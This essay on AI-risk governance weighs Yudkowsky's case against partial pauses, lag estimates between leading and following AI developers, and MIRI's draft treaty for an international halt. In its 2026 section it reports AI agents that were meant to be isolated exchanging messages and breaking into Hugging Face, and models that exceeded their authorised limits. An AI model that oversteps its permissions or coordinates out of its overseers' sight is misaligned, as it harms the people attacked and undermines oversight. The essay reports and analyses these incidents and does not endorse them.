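The two positions were still far apart in 2025. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* presents a cautious version of the gradual view, in which defensive AI might reduce the need for measures such as a global pause if it can decisively favour defence in the areas that matter most. This is a demanding condition, and the post treats it as something to investigate separately for each threat. In *The Problem*, MIRI argued that AIs may pass through the useful range too quickly. In Go, AIs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

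If research in general progressed as quickly as AI did in Go, a risk that falls by a tenth each year would have time to fall only from 5 percent to 4.5 percent. Mathematics has been somewhat slower. AIs were already attempting research problems in February 2026, and people were still checking and correcting their proofs in October. Those eight months are longer than the three days AlphaGo Zero needed, but they are very little time to secure the world's computers or persuade AI developers to be careful.

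## Why agreement was said not to be enough

Yudkowsky thought that an agreement among the leading developers to stop would only postpone the danger, because chips are widespread and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. Groups with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power therefore become able to build an AGI.

He made one exception, for "complete severe halts across the whole Earth" in both hardware and software progress. So his argument rules out agreements that leave some developers free to continue, or that stop chips from improving but not algorithms. To dismiss a complete worldwide halt as well, he needed a separate political claim, that governments would never impose one.

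### How far behind the followers are

Yudkowsky estimated that, at best, three months to two years would separate the first AGI from a fatal one. This assumed that people had already solved many other social problems. He later estimated that another five dangerous groups would emerge within two years of the first, or about one every five months.

Nobody can measure the delay for AGI yet, but researchers do measure it for existing models. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since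 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

These figures are near the bottom of Yudkowsky's range. They also give a rough idea of how much time an incomplete agreement would gain. If all the companies with closed models stopped and open-weight developers continued at the same pace, the open models would catch up in about four months. If every American company stopped but the Chinese ones didn't, the Chinese companies would catch up in about seven. An agreement that included both countries would presumably gain much more time, since few developers elsewhere are close to the frontier.

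The lag depends heavily on how one measures it. Companies release models in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leaders' scores. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can count from the leading model just above the follower, count from the one just below, or fit a smooth line. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6. It was eight months behind GPT-5, which scored 150.0, but only five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The leading models have gained about 15 points a year, so on a smooth line the average gap of 8 points equals about six months, not four. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is almost 11 points wide, more than the average gap.

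Other comparisons mostly suggest a longer lag. *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven months in understanding photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open models badly during private tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, says the gap has been three to seven months since the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, but warns that the usual tests run models in a simpler setup than people use for real programming.

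A small difference in scores doesn't necessarily mean a short delay. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's annual AI Index, which put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how quickly scores on the same test are rising.

### Why AGI might spread at a different speed

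Companies that sell access to their models help their competitors catch up. A competitor can train its own model on the leading model's answers (distillation) and can see which new abilities are possible before spending money to develop them. If a company built an AGI and kept it private, competitors would lose much of this help and might take longer to catch up than they do now.

Secrecy also makes the current lag look shorter than it is. Comparisons usually start from the day a company releases a model, but the company may have been using it for months. If companies typically used closed models internally for three months before release, and open ones came out immediately, a measured lag of four months would really be seven.

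An AGI could also speed up the leader's research. If the leader worked five times as fast, it would make twenty months of ordinary progress in the four months before a follower built its own AGI. But the follower's system would be just as dangerous, because an unaligned AI capable enough to kill everyone is a threat however far ahead the leader is. The larger lead would save lives only if the leader used it to protect people.

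Theft could shorten the lag to almost nothing, because someone who steals a trained model doesn't have to train one. Running many copies would still take a lot of chips.

The weakest groups in Yudkowsky's argument, such as hobbyists, currently download models they couldn't have trained themselves. *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match frontier AI's performance within a year or less. It also describes how GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Hobbyists have these abilities because a company chose to publish a model. If companies agreed to stop publishing models, hobbyists would fall much further behind, but rival companies and governments could still train their own.

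### Catching up with a tenth of the computing power

Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose the leader has just enough computing power to train an AGI, and a follower has a fraction *f* of that amount. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed by a factor *g* each year, the follower can train an AGI after ln(1/*f*)/ln(*g*) years, even without buying another chip.

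With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the follower needs about 25 months if efficiency triples each year and about 15 months if it grows sixfold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) supports the roughly threefold rate. It found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval gives a wait of 17 months to almost four years. The sixfold rate is slightly faster than the fast end of the interval.

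If the follower can also buy chips, the wait is shorter. The last two columns of the table are for a follower whose computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, roughly in line with recent growth in chip production.

| Follower's share of the leader's computing power | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows sixfold yearly | Triples, and follower adds chips | Sixfold, and follower adds chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
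| One tenth | 25 months | 15 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| One hundredth | 50 months | 31 months | 27 months | 20 months |
| One thousandth | 75 months | 46 months | 41 months | 31 months |

Each further tenfold gap in computing power adds the same number of months, so even a group with a thousandth of the leader's computing power eventually catches up. This is what Yudkowsky meant by increasingly weak actors. The calculation also shows why he insisted on stopping both kinds of progress. If nobody can add chips but algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the follower with a tenth of the computing power catches up in 25 months. If algorithms stop improving but the follower's chip supply keeps growing, it catches up in 30 months. Both must stop to keep it from ever catching up.

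But the leaders' withdrawal could also slow their followers' progress, because the leaders do much of the research that improves the algorithms. If it reduced the yearly algorithmic gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, and a follower couldn't add chips, the follower's wait would rise from 25 months to more than five and a half years. Yudkowsky would still be right that the leaders had only postponed the danger, but the delay would allow a lot of time for alignment research.

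Real followers have sometimes been much faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, yet it scored only 1.8 points lower and came out less than six months later. Better algorithms alone could explain this only if efficiency had risen more than a hundredfold a year, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed. Kimi's developers could also learn from other companies' published work and perhaps from the answers those companies' models gave. The formula therefore probably overstates how long a follower needs when it can imitate a released model.

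### Whether demonstrations could bring in outsiders

The technical argument shows that an agreement has to include nearly everyone and cover both chips and algorithms. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Critch accepted that a safe first AGI wouldn't be enough if other projects kept running. But he wrote that "the world" allows them to continue, not "the group" as the usual argument says, because a company with an AGI is not the only one that can stop them.

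Critch expected a company to develop other surprising abilities before it had an AGI. It could show these to influential people who had no stake in the company and hadn't believed such things were possible, and those people could then help bring in regulation, so the company wouldn't have to impose its own rules by force at the last minute. He thought there were many viable ways to regulate AI without one company doing all the work, but he didn't describe any in detail, and one commenter asked for three examples.

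The same commenter thought that humans, evolution and computers had for decades provided enough evidence, and saw no reason to expect a later turning point. Impressive demonstrations might also backfire, because they show investors how much money they could make. Another participant pointed out that self-driving cars and protein folding hadn't persuaded governments to act. A company would have to threaten something far more dramatic to get their attention, and that could start an arms race.

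A demonstration also has to come early enough. One commenter imagined an AGI developer whose nearest competitor is a day behind and has failed to align its system. The developer blows up Mars to prove that AI needs regulation, but the world ends after 20 hours of panic. Critch's proposal reduces this problem because the demonstrations come before AGI. Still, the outsiders have to agree on, pass and enforce rules before somebody crosses the fatal threshold, and nobody knows how close a given demonstration is to that threshold.

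Alarming people does not by itself get them to act together, hence the complaint that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. One commenter offered something closer to a plan, in which developers could sign a contract promising to stop their own projects once somebody built the first AGI and asked them to. In return, the AGI's creator would promise to treat them well. Force would then be necessary only against the few who refused to sign. But new developers keep becoming able to build an AGI, and the signatories would have to trust the creator's promise after giving up their only means of competing.

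### The gain-of-function challenge

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the best-known objection to Critch's proposal. He pointed to gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more infectious or deadly in order to study them. Governments had plenty of ideas for regulating this work and had seen frightening demonstrations of what it could do, he wrote, but they still hadn't banned it. He asked why they would jointly stop dangerous AI.

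Wentworth considered viruses the easier case because everybody knows what a plague looks like, while the most serious problems with an AI may be hard to notice. There is also far less money in making viruses more dangerous than in making AI more capable. He concluded that a developer who aimed to act alone would be several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for the hostility this would provoke.

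Yudkowsky challenged Critch's idea that humanity should prepare ways of shutting down hardware in an emergency. He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be "vastly simpler", before they discussed the much harder task. Critch replied that an outside observer might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but that giving up on cooperation wasn't productive.

Some people took the suggestion literally. One commenter had heard of plans to campaign for a ban on gain-of-function research as practice for banning dangerous AI. The campaigners would learn what works, or at least what doesn't, on a problem where failure was less likely to kill everyone. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI directly might turn one political party against the idea. The commenter didn't think biosecurity experts had considered this benefit when choosing their priorities.

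Others doubted that viruses were a good comparison. One of them argued that COVID-19 was terrible for people but made governments relatively stronger. A convincing demonstration that AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, so officials might react quite differently. The commenter expected officials to react but didn't know whether they would help or do harm.

Byrnes answered that a good theory of government should explain both why officials were funding gain-of-function research and why they would behave sensibly about AGI. If their behavior depended on who was in office, he suggested collecting more cases and estimating how often governments reduce such risks, which is better than arguing from one example. Participants brought up nuclear weapons, noting that the world has avoided the third world war that some of the cleverest people of the 1940s expected. Somebody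 else replied that governments had restrained biotechnology only because the Second World War made eugenics taboo, and nobody wants to wait for a comparable catastrophe with AI.

The history of gain-of-function research is more mixed than the challenge implies. The American government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, then lifted the moratorium in 2017. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it at home until officials had written a stricter policy. Wain-Hobson recalls in *Biosomething* that the order concerned work that could have "significant societal consequences".

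So the United States has now partly met the challenge, but the order controls only federal money, so it doesn't stop privately funded laboratories or other governments. It also came more than five years after the pandemic began. A similar delay after a frightening AI demonstration would be far longer than any current estimate of follower lag.

Wentworth later wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his prediction. There was still no ban on making AI more capable, and he didn't expect one, but governments had moved slightly closer to it.

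### What companies and governments did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them had joined the attack. Critch had imagined a company deliberately demonstrating an alarming ability to outsiders. The attack demonstrated one by accident, but publicly and on a real company.

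OpenAI first responded with a short, voluntary pause. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company interrupted part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September, about seven weeks after the attack, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at the highest hacking risk level in its own safety rules. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

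OpenAI went further in late September by pausing training of its latest models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the next version of Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Two days later, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first. Holding back a dangerous model is sensible whatever competitors do, because it prevents that model from causing harm. But as Yudkowsky argued, it doesn't stop anyone else from building a similar one.

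Some industry leaders recognised this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators may catch dangerous models, but letting evaluators in doesn't oblige a company to slow down. The other two steps might oblige companies to slow down, but no company can carry them out alone.

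Yudkowsky had named Facebook's AI laboratory as an example of a powerful developer whose leaders scorned talk of AGI safety. By September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg was saying that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But he also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, so an agreement to slow down would still have lacked Meta's support.

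Governments were more willing to discuss the subject than Yudkowsky had expected. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. Since these two countries have the strongest developers, talks between them could do more than any arrangement among American companies. But the governments had agreed only to talk and share information, not to limit what either builds.

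On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Days earlier, Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The outside auditors could still be useful, because companies judging the safety of their own products have a conflict of interest. A commenter on the gain-of-function debate had blamed a similar conflict among virologists for the lack of a lasting moratorium.

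The binding rules did much less to restrict development. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of frontier AI to register with the state from November 2026, and most of the law takes effect in January 2027. It doesn't require them to stop training more capable models. In July, the European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September, which suggests that at least one leading company saw the limits of voluntary promises.

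The events of 2026 are therefore evidence that governments can take the danger seriously, but not that they will stop it. Demonstrations brought in outsiders, as Critch predicted, and within three months the American president was discussing superintelligence with the companies and China. By early October, however, none of these measures legally limited how capable an AI anyone could build, and Yudkowsky's exception requires such a limit everywhere.

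The closest thing to a binding limit was an older measure, the American export controls that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A participant in the gain-of-function debate considered them proof that governments already treated AI differently from virus research. They show that a government will accept large costs to control AI. But the United States imposed them on a rival while its own companies kept building, so they may put Chinese companies further behind without slowing American ones.

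## MIRI's turn to an international halt

MIRI has been asking governments for a worldwide legal limit on AI since 2023. That March, an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and he explained his own proposal in TIME.

Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or their militaries. Governments would shut down every large GPU cluster, track every GPU sold, and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also thought that learning to build a superintelligence without killing everyone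 could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would hardly help.

Nine months earlier, *AGI Ruin* had described burning all the GPUs as a task for an aligned AI. Now Yudkowsky was asking governments to shut down the biggest clusters themselves. He didn't expect them to do it. In notes he added over the next two days, he wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted this one would ever be available.

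### Why MIRI changed its strategy

MIRI had changed direction before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began a new research programme in 2017, the year of its eight-step chain, but by December 2020 Soares had concluded that it had largely failed. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

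MIRI began its turn to policy in mid-2023, according to its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), and announced it in early 2024. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained that an international agreement had always looked very difficult. Until recently, MIRI had therefore put much more hope in using an aligned AI to end the danger, even though alignment research was progressing slowly. It had now lost more of that hope, and the public and politicians were more receptive than it had expected.

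Some of MIRI's staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and the models made it more plausible that someone could build a lethal AGI with few or no new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

The evidence about public opinion was more encouraging. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on Time's website for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, spoke publicly about the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing it to pandemics and nuclear war. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking Bourgon and the other guests how likely they thought AI was to cause doomsday.

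Visits to a web page show curiosity more than support, and senators who ask good questions may not pass laws. A participant in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, tested reactions by sending the article to four friends who didn't work on AI. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but favoured slowing down drastically because experts took the risk seriously. Another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

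Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. As a fallback, MIRI wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment they would need to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. One colleague disagreed with the new priorities and thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the longer run.

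### The draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) to explain to general readers why MIRI expects extinction, and concluded that governments should prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. They suggested that monitoring might cover any group of more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which acknowledges that its writers aren't policymakers and don't know international law well.

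In November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its own version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition of states led by the United States and China.

The agreement limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. It bans any new run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the data centre and check that the training code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models but may not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025.

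Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as guesses. The head of the coalition's technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it.

To enforce the limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered building, where inspectors could check that nobody was using the chips for banned training. The book website's *Article V Chip Consolidation* sets the same threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could keep running existing models. Companies could also make new chips,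 as long as inspectors tracked each one from the factory to a registered building.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training, because even the largest cluster exempt from registration would need about two years to reach the banned amount of computation. The table uses the draft's timetable for registering clusters and its assumption that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

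| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never |

The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register everything, so the timetable is already more lenient than the rule. The delay may not matter much, since most of the world's AI computing power is in the large clusters.

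In his article, Yudkowsky proposed lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms improved, but this stops working after a while. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, it will fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. A single H100 could then do in five hours what took 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. The draft agreement therefore also bans research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on training methods that evade monitoring, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

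Enforcing a ban on research means monitoring people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Officials would interview people who had worked on the banned subjects, keep track of their jobs, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. If somebody reported a suspicious site, the country it was in would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the coalition's demand.

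If someone broke the rules, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council would normally come first. As a last resort, any member could hack the offending project to sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never joined. The attacker would have to announce its target and the conditions for stopping, and couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government. A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable.

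These rules solve a problem with the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed, which requires each state to guess how close its rivals are to superintelligence. The draft assumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so members only have to establish that someone broke them. The disadvantage is that members might attack a harmless project.

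### How it compares with melting the GPUs

| | Melting the GPUs | The draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Destroys GPU farms and prevents anyone from networking more than one GPU | Registers and monitors every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Enforcement | Self-copying machines controlled by whoever has the AI | Governments, led by the United States and China |
| Better algorithms | Research continues | Bans most research on general-purpose AI |
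| Duration | Until somebody lifts the ban | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades |
| AI required | One that can design nanomachines | None |

Both plans leave ordinary home computers alone. But the agreement does more to address algorithms, because Yudkowsky's machines would look only for forbidden hardware. If researchers eventually needed only one GPU to train an AGI, the machines would have to start melting single GPUs too.

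The agreement is also weaker because it leaves the chips intact. If a government seized the monitored data centres on its own territory, and they held a million H100-equivalents, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days and one of 10²⁸ FLOP in about four months at the speed assumed in the table. Nobody knows whether either run would be enough to produce a superintelligence, but other governments might have only days or weeks to respond.

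Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else plenty of time to intervene. They chose monitoring instead because they thought it was feasible and because it would let people keep using the AIs they already had. Someone who doubts that governments would act within weeks has a good reason to prefer destroying the chips and factories.

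### What the halt is supposed to buy time for

In the draft agreement, the halt might end once alignment researchers had been solving problems for years, experts agreed on which methods work for a superintelligence, and governments had good protection against misuse and theft. A single, globally monitored project could then proceed carefully. World leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

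Yudkowsky and Soares have a more ambitious plan. They believe that humans at their current level of ability shouldn't try to align a superintelligence at all. People should first make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by uploading their minds, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. This resembles Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, except that humans would have to develop the technology themselves during the halt. As another advantage, Bourgon mentioned that regulators may find it very hard to tell when a new AI is safe, whereas success in making people smarter is easier to recognise and the risks are much lower.

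MIRI's readers disagreed about whether this was realistic. One thought that uploading was many decades away and that breeding much smarter people by selecting embryos could take a century or two. Another warned that even the kindest person, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, might destroy humanity by accident. Someone replied that an upload would at least think much more like a human than an AI would. Yudkowsky had set up a prediction market on how AGI might turn out well, and the leading answer at the time was a halt long enough for enhancement or uploading. Traders in another market thought uploading was very unlikely to arrive before AGI, so the halt would probably have to come first.

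The draft agreement could also hinder this plan. It would let the coalition restrict other kinds of AI research that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, and it gives connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells, as an example. People trying to upload a brain would probably need that research. The restriction makes sense because somebody might also learn from a detailed brain scan how to build an unaligned AI, but the coalition would have to find a way to allow the research for uploading without allowing its use for building such an AI.

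### Whether MIRI reversed its argument

One reading is that MIRI changed its forecast but not its argument. *AGI Ruin* already made an exception for a complete worldwide halt, which is roughly what the treaty asks for. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky saw no way for a few major governments to win if they were unwilling to risk nuclear war, and two years later he called for governments to be willing to take that risk. The draft agreement also reflects his view that a partial halt only postpones the danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and one by the United States and China without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years.

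On this reading, a small shift in the odds was enough to change MIRI's priorities. Suppose it had once given alignment a 5 percent chance of succeeding in time and a halt 1 percent, and later gave them 1 and 2 percent. It would then switch to promoting a halt while still expecting both to fail. (MIRI didn't publish numbers like these.)

The other reading is that Yudkowsky and MIRI had dismissed politics too quickly. Yudkowsky had rejected, largely on political grounds, both Ngo's idea of monitoring every AGI project and Critch's idea of preparing to shut down hardware in an emergency. MIRI now wants governments to do both. The draft agreement also relies on AI chips being expensive, specialised and made by a handful of companies, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's remark that "GPUs are everywhere".

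The second reading is convincing about what people can do. Yudkowsky had said he knew of no sufficient act that people could carry out without a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. If they are right, the obstacle was a lack of political will, and MIRI could have started trying to create it much earlier, though it might have made no progress before ChatGPT.

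But governments haven't yet proved Yudkowsky's political pessimism wrong. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. The talks and voluntary promises of 2026 fell far short of a halt.

### Can inspectors find everything?

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. If a government secretly collected 100,000 of the H100s smuggled into China, it could reach the banned level of training compute in three hours.

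MIRI proposes combining many imperfect methods to detect secret projects, including sales records, satellite pictures, electricity use, interviews and whistleblowers. A secret project would have to evade all of them. This approach is reasonable for finding a project with thousands of chips and employees, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

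The inspections also have a serious loophole, because inspecting a suspicious site requires the consent of every member of the coalition's Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still use its spies and satellites, and could treat the refusal as a reason for suspicion, but it would again have to judge its rival without an inspector's report.

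Newer AI models may also make a halt harder to verify. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think existing models could do much to advance superintelligence just by running, so inspectors only had to distinguish running a model from training one. They warned that this would get harder if governments waited. Since then, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face and AIs have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Under an agreement adopted now, inspectors might also have to monitor what people do with existing models, which would be far more intrusive.

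### What if a major power refuses?

The agreement can't work without both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to want it once they understand the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. They suggest starting with less demanding steps, such as secure communication channels and confidential reports about powerful AIs, and adding binding limits later. Early steps could build trust, but AI might advance faster than the negotiations.

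Other countries would have an incentive to join because only members could own large clusters. Yudkowsky wrote that a plan requiring every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible. The allies would therefore have to be prepared to go ahead even if, for example, Russia refused.

That gives the two leading governments a great deal of power. Unless they chose to add members to the Executive Council, they could change the agreement for everyone else without a vote. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build an aligned superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. This is a strange argument for MIRI to rely on, because MIRI expects a superintelligence built soon to kill everyone, including its owners. Someone who shares that expectation can more simply argue that the risk of authoritarian rule is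 worth taking to avoid extinction.

### The risk of war

Many readers of the Time article thought Yudkowsky had proposed using nuclear weapons. He replied that he wanted to keep the taboo against using them first. He said the allies should be willing to destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones. He also objected when people described this as a call for violence. He wrote that every law ultimately depends on force, and that there is an important difference between lawful and unlawful force.

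Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor as a precedent, and Scher and colleagues add the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Members of the agreement would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a country that had refused to join would not have made that promise.

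One participant in the forum discussion, who put the risk of extinction below 20 percent, called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal. If a strike carried a 5 percent risk of a nuclear war that killed two billion people, the expected loss would be 100 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the strike would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points to be worth it. Someone could believe the total risk from AI is much higher than that and still doubt that one data centre accounts for so much of it. Yudkowsky answered that the allies should make the threat unmistakably clear in advance, so that no country would build the data centre expecting them to back down.
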